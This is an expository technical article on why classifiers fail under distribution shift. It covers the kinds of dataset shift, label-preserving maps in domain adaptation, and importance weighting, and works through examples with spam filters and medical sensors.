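# Why transferred classifiers fail under distribution shift: the assumption that source and target domains share a geometry

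## Domains, classifiers and the ways data can shift

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and labels it "spam" or "not spam". Engineers build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on many inputs with known labels. The standard theory assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as these training examples, but often they do not. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe a company that trains a spam filter on its current users' mail and wants to use it for a new user. The old filter ought to help because people mostly agree about what counts as spam, but each person receives a different mix of mail. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies when such a transfer works and how to improve it.

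### Domains, the best classifier and two kinds of error

A domain is a joint distribution P(x,y) over inputs x and their labels y. Here, it gives the probability that the next message to arrive is x and has label y. The current users' mail is the source domain, P_s(x,y), and the new user's mail is the target domain, P_t(x,y). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) also includes the sets of possible inputs and labels in its definition of a domain. It uses "domain adaptation" when those sets stay the same and only the probabilities differ, and "transfer learning" as a wider term that lets the sets differ too.

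Summing the joint distribution P(x,y) over the labels gives the input distribution P(x), the probability of each message. Dividing P(x,y) by P(x) gives the labelling rule P(y|x), the probability of each label given the message. The rule uses probabilities because the same message can be welcome one day and a nuisance another. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this stochastic labelling and point out that label noise and unrecorded causes make it the normal case in practice. A rule that fixes one label for each input is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1.

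Older papers may define "domain" differently. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used the word for the input distribution alone and assumed that source and target shared one labelling rule, so two users could not label the same message differently. By 2010 the same group had given each domain its own labelling function.

A domain's Bayes classifier picks the label with the highest P(y|x) for each x, which gives it the lowest error rate possible in that domain. In Kouw and Loog's example, a doctor who knows only a patient's cholesterol level x compares P(healthy|x) with P(disease|x) and chooses the larger. Even this classifier makes mistakes. If 70% of the messages with a certain wording are spam, filing them all as spam is wrong 30% of the time, and no other decision based on the wording does better. A trained classifier approximates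 the source domain's Bayes classifier from a finite sample. The target domain's Bayes classifier may be different.

For any classifier h, the source error is the probability of a wrong label on source data, and the target error is the same quantity on target data:

ε_s(h) = P_s(h(x) ≠ y)

ε_t(h) = P_t(h(x) ≠ y)

A developer can estimate the source error by holding back some labelled source examples. Estimating the target error directly requires target labels, which the developer usually lacks.

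The gap between source error and target error is easy to overlook. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) pooled 53,973 emails from three public collections, held back a fifth for testing, and trained a filter on the rest. The filter labelled 95.41% of the held-back emails correctly, a source error of about 4.6%. It works by adding up a learned weight for each word. Of the words they list for legitimate mail, "enron" and "vince" have the strongest weights, with "houston" close behind. One of the collections contains the mail of Enron, a Houston energy company, so these words are good evidence of legitimate mail for someone who worked there but nearly useless for anyone else. Testing on the held-back emails could not reveal this problem because they came from the same collections. Chakravorty and colleagues noticed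 the bias, but they tested the filter on only three messages from outside the collections, all written by hand, which is far too few to estimate a target error.

A classifier can score much lower on data from a new domain. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious email, cites an experiment by Misra and Rayz with a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT. The model scored 0.94 on mail from its own domain and 0.72 on mail from other collections. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

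### Two factorisations and four kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first product corresponds to a message arriving and a reader then judging it. In the second, P(y) is the proportion of each class and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class, as if a sender first decided to send spam and then wrote it. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between the products by causal direction. They use the second for medical diagnosis, because a disease causes its symptoms, and the first for credit card fraud, because the customer's behaviour determines the class. They define some shifts only for problems with a particular causal direction. Kouw and Loog impose no such condition, and both products equal the joint distribution whichever way the causation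 runs.

Each of the four factors can change between source and target, and each change has a name.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The new user works in construction and the old users worked in universities, so different messages arrive, but all of them would agree on the label of any given message. For images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. If nothing else changes, selecting examples by their inputs alone always produces covariate shift. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, generates shifted datasets by giving each row a weight b(x) that is larger near a randomly chosen centre. The new joint distribution is b(x)P(x,y)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Summing over y gives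 the new input distribution, b(x)P(x)/Z. Dividing the joint distribution by the input distribution cancels b(x) and Z, which leaves the old P(y|x).

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x). For example, one user reads a shop's newsletter every week and another reports the same newsletter as spam. Kouw and Loog describe a system that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications. The people assigning labels later start to count more conditions as complications, so the right answers change even though the patients are the same. Concept shift is also called Y|X shift or posterior drift. Kouw and Loog, like many authors, use the term only when P(x) stays the same. Here it covers any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes.

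**Label shift** is a change in the class proportions P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, the new user's address leaks and spam rises from 50% to 80% of incoming mail, but the spam still resembles other users' spam. Label shift also occurs when a factory improves its maintenance policy and then has fewer faults, each with the usual symptoms. Other names for label shift are prior shift, prior probability shift and target shift.

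**Conditional shift** is a change in P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within a class. It happens, for example, when spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. *AURA* compiles figures for two widely used filters, tested on phishing mail before and after a language model rephrased it. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are phishing with the share of phishing messages caught, fell from 0.968 to 0.888 for Gmail's filter and from 0.958 to 0.877 for SpamAssassin. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses "conditional shift" only when the class proportions, P(y), stay fixed, and "generalized target shift" when they change too.

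### Why the kinds overlap

It is tempting to treat the four names as separate boxes and to ask which one a given problem belongs in. Bayes' rule shows that this does not work. Under label shift P(x|y) is the same in both domains, so the target labelling rule is

P_t(y|x) = P(x|y) P_t(y) / P_t(x)

Write this once for spam and once for not-spam, then divide. P_t(x) cancels, and so does everything else that the two domains do not share, apart from the class proportions:

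(odds of spam given x in the target) = (odds of spam given x in the source) × r

Here r is the overall odds of spam in the target divided by the overall odds in the source. If the proportion of spam differs between the two, r is not 1, and the labelling rule changes at every x where the label was uncertain.

If a phrase occurs in 30% of spam and 20% of other mail, and half of the existing users' mail is spam, then a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 60%. For a new user whose mail is only 10% spam, the probability is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.18), or about 14%. The Bayes classifier therefore files the message as spam for the existing users but delivers it to the new one, even though the phrase is equally common in spam, and in other mail, for both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show the same effect with a continuous input, using two classes that are bell curves with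 variance 0.5, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. The best boundary is at 0 when the classes are equally common, and moves to about −0.23 when the right-hand class grows to 80% of the data.

The exception is when the input fully determines the label. The odds are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them by r has no effect. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold in this case.

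Under covariate shift, the target's class proportions are the sum of P_t(x)P(y|x) over all inputs, so they usually change when P_t(x) does. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) addresses how to estimate the new proportions. A change in P(x|y) alters both P(x) and P(y|x), as *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) notes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged. But if P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only when P(x) does, so that definition describes a kind of covariate shift instead.

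The names are better read as claims about what stays fixed, because the developer can carry a fixed factor over from the source. When both factors of a product change freely, the developer has nothing to carry over. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called such cases impossible to solve at the time, but Kouw and Loog write that learning will often fail unless the domains are related in some other way that a method can exploit.

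### Learning without target labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled examples from the source domain but only inputs from the target domain. The word "unsupervised" refers to the target, since training relies mainly on the source labels. *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples* (Bickel and Scheffer, 2006) covers the case of email, with labelled messages from public sources and an unlabelled inbox for each user. Correcting for the difference between the two gave better filters than assuming that they came from one distribution. In a medical example from *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019), the source is a hospital in Budapest with known diagnoses of heart disease. The target is a hospital in Long Beach, California, that supplies its patients' ages and cholesterol levels but no diagnoses.

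Target inputs provide information about P_t(x) but, on their own, none about P_t(y|x). Suppose two new users receive exactly the same mail, but only one wants the newsletters. Any method that uses only their unlabelled inboxes must give them the same filter, which will be wrong about the newsletters for one of them. Target inputs can provide information about target labels only if something links the two domains.

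When at least one target example is labelled, the problem is usually called semi-supervised domain adaptation. A single "not spam" click on a newsletter is enough to tell the two users apart, but a handful of labels gives only a noisy estimate of the error. With 20 labels and a true error of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues, in the 2010 paper, therefore train the classifier to minimise α times its error on the target labels plus (1 − α) times its error on the source labels. Setting α to 0 ignores the new user's clicks, and setting it to 1 ignores the source data. In their experiments on classifying sentiment in text, intermediate values did better than either extreme.

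### Support and push-forward

Two further ideas make it possible to say where a distribution sits and what happens when a map moves it.

The support of a distribution is roughly the region of input space where it puts probability. More precisely, a point x is in the support if every open neighbourhood of x has probability greater than zero. If all the source users' mail is in English, a message in Portuguese lies outside the source support, and computing the source labelling rule for that message would mean dividing zero by zero. Chen and Xia note that source data do not determine P_s(y|x) outside the source support, so its average over target inputs there can take arbitrary values. The phrase "the same at every x" in the definition of covariate shift therefore has a clear meaning only where both domains put probability. Beyond that region, it is an extra assumption about messages the source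 users never received.

A map T from source inputs to target inputs turns one distribution into another, its push-forward, written T#P_s. To sample from the push-forward, draw x from P_s and apply T. Equivalently, the probability of a set B of target inputs is the source probability of everything that T sends into B:

(T#P_s)(B) = P_s({x : T(x) is in B})

If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and T(x) = 2x + 3, the push-forward is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 4. In the mail example, T might translate English messages into Portuguese, and T#P_s would be the distribution of the translated messages.

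Maps can also merge inputs. Chakravorty and colleagues delete every web link before their filter processes a message. A bank's real notice and a thief's copy of it, identical except for the link, then become the same input, whose probability is the sum of the two original probabilities. Ben-David and colleagues show in the 2006 paper that the new labelling rule at a merged point is the average of the old one over the inputs mapped to it. If the two notices are equally common, a label that was certain before the links were deleted now has a probability of one half.

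A map T aligns the two input distributions when T#P_s(x) = P_t(x), a condition that does not involve the label y. The shared-geometry assumption is that some such map also preserves the labels and that the available data are enough to find it.

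## What a label-preserving map guarantees

Without some assumption of this kind, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low target error, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it receives. Target inputs alone do not determine the target labels, as the example of the two users with identical mail showed.

### Two worlds with the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by comparing two imaginary worlds. Both have the same labelled source data and the same target inputs, but every target message that is spam in world A is legitimate in world B, and vice versa.

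An algorithm receives the same data in either world, so it returns the same classifier h. At each target input, h is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its two target errors therefore add up to 1:

ε_A(h) + ε_B(h) = 1

The two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. The same is true of the average errors of a randomized algorithm.

The argument holds even when the two domains look almost identical. In one construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source occupies the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered points. If the points are close together, every interval contains nearly the same share of both distributions, yet the target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Both cases satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both domains and so the source and target labelling rules cannot conflict.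 Giving each target point a tiny probability in the source would make the domains overlap, but a finite source sample would rarely include any of those points.

Earlier work had found two conditions that together are sufficient for transfer: the input distributions are close, and some classifier from a limited family has low error in both domains. The second condition is already a claim about the target labels.

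One can object that the argument relies on a worst case nobody expects, a new user with exactly the opposite taste in mail. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They put a probability distribution over possible pairs of domains and labelling rules, and measure how uncertain the target labels remain once the algorithm has its data. They prove that this remaining uncertainty sets a lower limit on the average error of any algorithm. If world A is nine times as likely as world B, the best policy is to assume A, which gives an average target error of 10%. The improvement over 50% comes entirely from the prior belief in A, not from the data.

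The developer cannot measure the loss of accuracy from unlabelled data either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for arbitrary classifiers, the source distribution and the target inputs determine the target accuracy only if they also determine P_t(y|x). Suppose again that a phrase occurs in 30% of spam and 20% of other mail, and that half of existing users' mail is spam. A crude filter flags every message containing the phrase, which turns up in 25% of existing users' messages and 21% of a new user's. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. If only the class proportions have changed, 10% of the new mail is spam and the filter mislabels 25% of the messages, but if P(y|x) has stayed the same, it mislabels about 45%.

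### The assumption and its three claims

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, propose a link between the domains that does not require their inputs to overlap. They assume that an unknown transformation T, possibly nonlinear, turned source inputs into target inputs and left the labels alone:

T#P_s(x) = P_t(x)

P_t(y|T(x)) = P_s(y|x)

In *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019) write this as a single map on labelled examples that sends (x, y) to (T(x), y).

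A change of measuring equipment is the most natural case. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) describes an image as the output of a measuring process m applied to an underlying state L, such as a patient's tissue. A new scanner replaces m_s with m_t. If m_s is invertible, T = m_t ∘ m_s⁻¹ maps the old scanner's image of a patient to the new scanner's image of the same patient. The diagnosis stays the same if it depends only on the tissue. For T to align the input distributions as well, the two scanners must be used on the same mix of patients. This separate condition is easy to forget when the second scanner is in a different hospital.

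Eastwood and colleagues also point out that common test sets for domain adaptation do not fit this description. In Office-31, a collection of images of office objects, "desk chair" means different things in the source and in the target, and a change of camera would not produce that difference.

The shared-geometry assumption combines three claims: alignment (the first equation above), label preservation (the second), and recoverability, which means that the available data and the developer's assumptions about T single out this map. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022) separate these claims in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, though their maps run from target to source.

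Unlabelled data can test only alignment. For the two users with identical mail, the identity map aligns their mail perfectly but gives the newsletters the wrong labels, so it is spurious.

A label-preserving map answers the two-worlds argument only if the developer can recover it. Suppose that half the source mail is spam and that the target inputs form two equally large groups, L and R. In world A the spam is in L, and in world B it is in R. Each world can have its own label-preserving map, one sending source spam to L and the other to R, so knowing that such a map exists doesn't tell the developer which world they are in. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which a classifier could rely on either of two coordinates. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can determine which coordinate to use.

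### How the error carries over

Suppose now that the developer has the right T and that it is invertible. The classifier h ∘ T⁻¹ takes a target input, carries it back to the source with T⁻¹ and applies h there. Write E_s for an average over source inputs x and E_t for an average over target inputs x′. The target error is

ε_t(h ∘ T⁻¹) = E_t[ P_t(y ≠ h(T⁻¹(x′)) | x′) ]

By alignment, drawing x′ from the target is the same as drawing x from the source and setting x′ = T(x). Then T⁻¹(x′) is just x:

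ε_t(h ∘ T⁻¹) = E_s[ P_t(y ≠ h(x) | T(x)) ]

Label preservation replaces the target labelling rule at T(x) with the source rule at x:

ε_t(h ∘ T⁻¹) = E_s[ P_s(y ≠ h(x) | x) ] = ε_s(h)

A label-preserving map guarantees that the target error equals the source error for every classifier h. This equality does not depend on the distance between the two domains. A developer can therefore estimate the target error from labelled source examples alone.

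The same steps show that any target classifier g has the same error as g ∘ T on the source, even if T is not invertible. This result justifies the procedure of Courty and colleagues, who use T to move labelled source examples into the target domain and train a new classifier there. A map that merges inputs is acceptable only if those inputs had the same P(y|x). For example, a map that deletes links fails this condition if it merges a bank's notice with a thief's copy of it, because the two have different labels.

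Flamary and colleagues also conclude that the lowest achievable error must be the same in both domains. This rules out some of the cases that motivated the assumption. Both papers list sensor drift and thermal noise as examples of T. A steady drift is a map, but fresh random noise usually blurs the classes together and raises the lowest achievable error. When it does, no label-preserving map between the domains can exist.

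In practice T is an estimate. If the loss and the classifier both change gradually with their inputs, Flamary and colleagues show that the target loss is at most the source loss plus a constant times the average distance between where the true and estimated maps send each source input. The bound in their paper is for linear maps. They tested it on simulated data with ten measurements per example. They applied a random linear map and added 10 to half of the measurements, as if half the sensors had lost their calibration. The unadapted classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. With an estimated map, the error approached the lowest achievable as the sample sizes grew.

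Much of the guarantee depends on the map preserving labels. *Learning representations that are closed-form Monge mapping optimal* (2023) gives a bound without additional terms for a linear map under favourable assumptions, and a second bound for a map that only aligns the distributions. The second bound includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the mapped source data and the target data, which can't be computed without target labels.

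### Why the class proportions must match

The proportion of a class is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, so the same two substitutions apply to it:

P_t(y) = E_t[ P_t(y|x′) ] = E_s[ P_t(y|T(x)) ] = E_s[ P_s(y|x) ] = P_s(y)

If the class proportions differ between the source and target domains, that label shift alone makes the assumption false, because no map, however flexible, can satisfy both of the assumption's equations.

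Courty and colleagues require equal proportions only for one variant of their method, which discourages source examples of different classes from landing on the same target example. They call the requirement mild because the method still works when the proportions differ slightly. The derivation shows that the requirement follows from their basic assumption in every variant.

A mismatch in label proportions between source and target sets a minimum error for the transferred classifier. Suppose that 50% of the source mail is spam and that h labels all of it correctly. After any aligning, invertible map, h ∘ T⁻¹ flags 50% of the target mail. If 80% of that mail is spam, the classifier must miss spam amounting to at least 30% of all messages. A difference of two percentage points would cause at least two points of error, which fits the experience that small deviations are tolerable. To detect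 the mismatch, the developer needs information about P_t(y), such as a few target labels or a published figure for how common a disease is.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose a sensor's readings in the source domain are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for healthy patients and mean 4 for ill ones. The two groups are equally common, so the best classifier labels a patient ill when the reading exceeds 2. This threshold is 2 standard deviations from each mean, so the source error is 2.3%.

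A replacement sensor reads 3 units too high, so T(x) = x + 3 and the groups become N(3,1) and N(7,1). The old threshold of 2 now classifies 84% of healthy patients as ill and still classifies almost every ill patient correctly, for a target error of about 42%. The moved classifier h ∘ T⁻¹ subtracts 3 from the reading before comparing it with 2, which is equivalent to using a threshold of 5 and brings the error back to 2.3%.

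A developer who knows that the fault is a constant offset can estimate the offset without labels. The average reading was 2 on the old sensor and is 5 on the new one, so the offset is 3. A somewhat wrong estimate does limited harm. With an estimate of 2.5, the threshold is 4.5 and the error is about 3.7%.

The method fails without warning if the proportion of ill patients also changes. Suppose 80% of the new patients are ill. The average reading is then 6.2, so the method estimates an offset of 4.2 and sets the threshold at 6.2. That threshold misses 21% of the ill patients and gives a total error of 17%, whereas a threshold of 5 would still have given 2.3%.

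Noise breaks the assumption in a different way. If the new sensor has no offset but adds random noise with variance 3, the groups become N(0,4) and N(4,4). The best threshold is still 2, but its error is now 16%, and no transformation of the readings can reduce it to 2.3%.

### Comparison with covariate shift

Covariate shift keeps label preservation but drops alignment. It takes T to be the identity, so P_t(y|x) = P_s(y|x). Without alignment, the derivation of equal errors fails at its first substitution. A classifier has the same chance of a mistake at any given x in both domains, but the target distribution weights the inputs differently, so the total error can be higher or lower than in the source.

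Neither assumption implies the other. With the original sensor, a reading of 2.5 meant an 88% chance of illness, but with the replacement it means a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The chance of illness at a given reading has changed, so comparing raw readings shows concept shift. Subtracting 3 from the new readings before comparing them removes the shift entirely.

Both assumptions can hold for the same data. Gulrajani and Hashimoto note that when the source and target inputs do not overlap, a problem that has a label-preserving map is also consistent with covariate shift. In that case, covariate shift does not constrain the labels of the target inputs, so all the useful information is in the map.

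### Stronger and weaker versions

The assumption becomes weaker as T gains freedom. Starting from the two groups N(0,1) and N(4,1), each version allows targets like these:

| Version | What it allows | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No change | N(0,1) and N(4,1) |
| Isometry | Shifts, rotations and reflections, which keep all distances | N(3,1) and N(7,1) |
| Linear map with a shift | Stretching and shearing as well | N(3,4) and N(11,4), from T(x) = 2x + 3 |
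| General invertible map | Any reversible change | Two curves with long right tails, from T(x) = eˣ |
| One map per class | A separate change for each class | N(3,1) and N(5,1) |

Methods that learn features often aim for the identity version, although it looks trivial for raw inputs. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses it this way: if the features have the same distribution and the same P(y|feature) in both domains, every predictor built on them has the same error in both.

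The most literal reading of "shared geometry" is that an isometry maps the source onto the target, so the target is the source in a different position. Even then the map is ambiguous, because a reflection can align the two bell curves and swap the classes. Linear maps allow more kinds of change and therefore more kinds of error. Flamary and colleagues say they avoid the impossibility theorem by making the strong assumption that T is linear and moves the source onto the target at the least transport cost.

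If T can be any invertible map, the claim that a suitable T exists rules out almost nothing. Suppose that the inputs vary continuously, that each input determines its label, and that the class proportions match. Then some map carries the first source class onto the first target class, another does the same for the second class, and together they form a label-preserving map. Such a map exists between heart scans, half of them from ill patients, and photographs of animals, half of them dogs. It would be useless for diagnosis or for recognising dogs, because the unlabelled data give no way to find it. The weaker the restriction on T, the more the whole assumption depends on recoverability.

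Giving each class its own map is a different kind of relaxation. Zhang and colleagues introduced the location-scale model in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) states it in a general form: for each class y there are an invertible matrix W(y) and a vector b(y) such that, if x follows P_s(x|y), then

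W(y)x + b(y) follows P_t(x|y)

The class proportions may also change. Label shift is the special case in which W(y) is the identity and b(y) is zero for every class. A single linear map is the special case in which all classes share one W and one b and the proportions stay fixed. The model therefore assumes less than the linear version, but it does not cover the general version, which allows curved maps.

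The error guarantee no longer holds when each class has its own map. A new target input has no label, so the developer can't tell which class's map to undo. The developer can still move the labelled source examples, each by its own class's map, reweight the classes and train a new classifier on the result, but the new classifier's error may differ from the source error. If the healthy group moves by 3 and the ill group by only 1, the target groups are N(3,1) and N(5,1), and the lowest achievable error rises from 2.3% to 16%. If the ill group moves by 5 instead, the error falls to about 0.1%.

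Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, found the location-scale model too restrictive to require of every feature, because many features are noisy or cannot be matched by any shift and rescaling. Their method searches for a smaller set of linear combinations of the features that do fit the model, and estimates the new class proportions at the same time. It also penalises large class-specific corrections. They assume that the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, so that P(y) and P(x|y) change independently.

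Some limit on the per-class changes is essential. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) describes conditional shift as ill-posed in general, because the target inputs do not determine P_t(x|y), and gives location-scale changes as a case where the inputs do determine it. Several source domains can partly replace a fixed formula for the changes. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that, for each label, the conditional distributions that vary between domains belong to one family with few parameters. The target's conditional distributions must belong to that family too, and unlabelled target data cannot confirm this without further assumptions.

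## When only the inputs move: covariate shift and the overlap of the two domains

Under covariate shift the developer needs no map between the domains, since only P(x) changes. In the heart disease data from Budapest and Long Beach, the Long Beach patients are older on average. If age and cholesterol predict heart disease in the same way at both hospitals, the Budapest diagnoses are also valid evidence about patients in Long Beach. Even so, Kouw and Loog show that a linear classifier trained on the Budapest patients has a boundary that fits the older Long Beach group poorly.

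A classifier can fail like this for three reasons. The model class may be too simple to be right everywhere, so training leaves the errors where the source has little data. The source may have too few examples where most of the target lies. Or the target may contain inputs that the source never produces. Weighting the examples helps with the first problem and more source data helps with the second, but neither helps with the third.

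### A model too simple for both domains

Suppose that in both domains the correct label is 1 exactly when x is between 0 and 2. The developer allows only single-threshold rules, which give one label to everything above some point and the other label to everything below. No such rule can mark out an interval, so every rule mislabels some values of x.

The source puts 99% of its mass uniformly on [−1, 1] and 1% uniformly on [1, 3]. The target reverses these shares. The rule "1 if x is above 0" is wrong only between 2 and 3, and the rule "1 if x is below 2" is wrong only between −1 and 0:

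| Rule | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if x is above 0 | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 if x is below 2 | 49.5% | 0.5% |

Training on the source selects the first rule because it is the best single-threshold rule there. More source examples would not change that choice, and the rule would score 99.5% on held-out source data. On the target, its accuracy is barely above 50%. If the developer had also allowed rules based on intervals, one rule would have been right in both domains.

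### Importance weighting

The standard remedy is to count each source example in proportion to how common its input is in the target. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the method to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. The derivation starts from the target error, written as an average over target inputs:

ε_t(h) = ∫ P_t(x) P(y ≠ h(x) | x) dx

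The labelling rule needs no subscript because it is the same in both domains. Multiplying and dividing by P_s(x) turns this into an average over source examples:

ε_t(h) = ∫ P_s(x) w(x) P(y ≠ h(x) | x) dx = E_s[ w(x) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x)

The term 1{h(x) ≠ y} is 1 when the classifier makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. The developer can estimate the target error of any classifier from labelled source examples, as long as P_s(x) is positive wherever P_t(x) is.

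In the threshold example, the weight is 1/99 on [−1, 1] and 99 on [1, 3]. The rule "x above 0" has a weighted error of 0.5% × 99 = 49.5%, and the rule "x below 2" has a weighted error of 49.5% × 1/99 = 0.5%. Weighted training therefore switches to the second rule, which is the right one for the target.

The weights depend only on inputs, so the developer can estimate them without target labels. Kouw and Loog describe several ways to do this. One is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that x came from the target estimate w(x). Another, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that bring the average features of the weighted source as close as possible to those of the target. A third weights each source example by the number of target inputs that lie nearer to it than to any other source example.

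Kouw and Loog also point out that, with unlimited data, weighting improves the classifier only if the model class does not contain the correct rule. If it does, ordinary training finds that rule too, and the weights only add noise.

### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate then depends mostly on a few examples. In the threshold problem, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 200 source examples contains none between 2 and 3. In that case, the rule "x above 0" makes no training mistakes, so its weighted training error is zero whatever the weights are.

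A general measure of this cost is the effective sample size. If each example contributes noise with variance σ², an ordinary average of n examples has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², so it is as noisy as an ordinary average of (Σw)²/Σw² examples. The weights average 1 over the source, so for large samples this comes to about

n_eff = n / E_s[w(x)²]

In the threshold example, the mean squared weight is about 98, so 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 102. Roughly that many source examples fall in [1, 3], where nearly all of the target distribution lies.

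For bell curves the calculation is exact. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(m,1), the weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and its mean square is exp(m²):

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Mean squared weight | Worth of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 |

At m = 3, half the target lies above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 source examples do. An effective sample size computed from the observed weights will usually be too large, because the largest contributions to the mean squared weight come from inputs near 6, which a sample of this size almost certainly lacks.

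Small shifts add up when there are many inputs. If a patient record has 100 independent measurements and each moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(100 × 0.04), or about 55. It would be the same if a single measurement moved by 2 standard deviations, although a plot of any one of the 100 would show almost no change.

Most of that loss may be avoidable. If the diagnosis depends on only one of the 100 measurements, the developer can compute the weights from that measurement alone, and the 10,000 examples then have an effective sample size of about 9,600. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to cases where nobody knows in advance which features matter. The method learns a small set of features from the source labels, estimates the weights from those features, and then trains a weighted classifier.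 It had the highest average accuracy of four variants over six datasets. However, the learned features may leave out something relevant. Two patients with the same features may then differ in their chance of illness, and P(y|features) can change between the domains even though P(y|x) does not.

The mean squared weight can also be infinite, in which case Kouw and Loog warn that the weighted classifier may not converge. It is infinite when the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(0,2). These distributions overlap everywhere, but the target produces extreme values far more often than the source does. In the other direction, from the wider N(0,2) to the narrower N(0,1), no weight exceeds 1.42 and 10,000 examples are worth about 8,700.

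A common compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of λ as a tradeoff between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. In the bell curve example with m = 2, lowering λ from 1 to 1/2 raises the effective sample size from 180 to 3,700, but the weighted source is then N(1,1), whose mean is only halfway to the target's. The best λ depends on things the developer does not know, such as how wrong the model class is.

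### Weighting in large neural networks

A large neural network can usually fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for importance weights to trade off against each other. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still matter in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

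They also compared 17 weightings, taking a majority vote over nine runs for each. On an average test image, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because voting removes some of the randomness, but they suggest that the weights had little effect. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading effect on the same photographs.

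The explanation is clearest for a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, long training moves the boundary towards the one that is farthest from the nearest examples of either class. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies do not change which boundary that is. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory, including for deep networks, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

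Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, partly restores the effect of weighting, but the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the density ratio. Stopping training early also restores the effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), a network learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it began to tell the two rare digits apart at step 183, whereas with weights it had improved on all four by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

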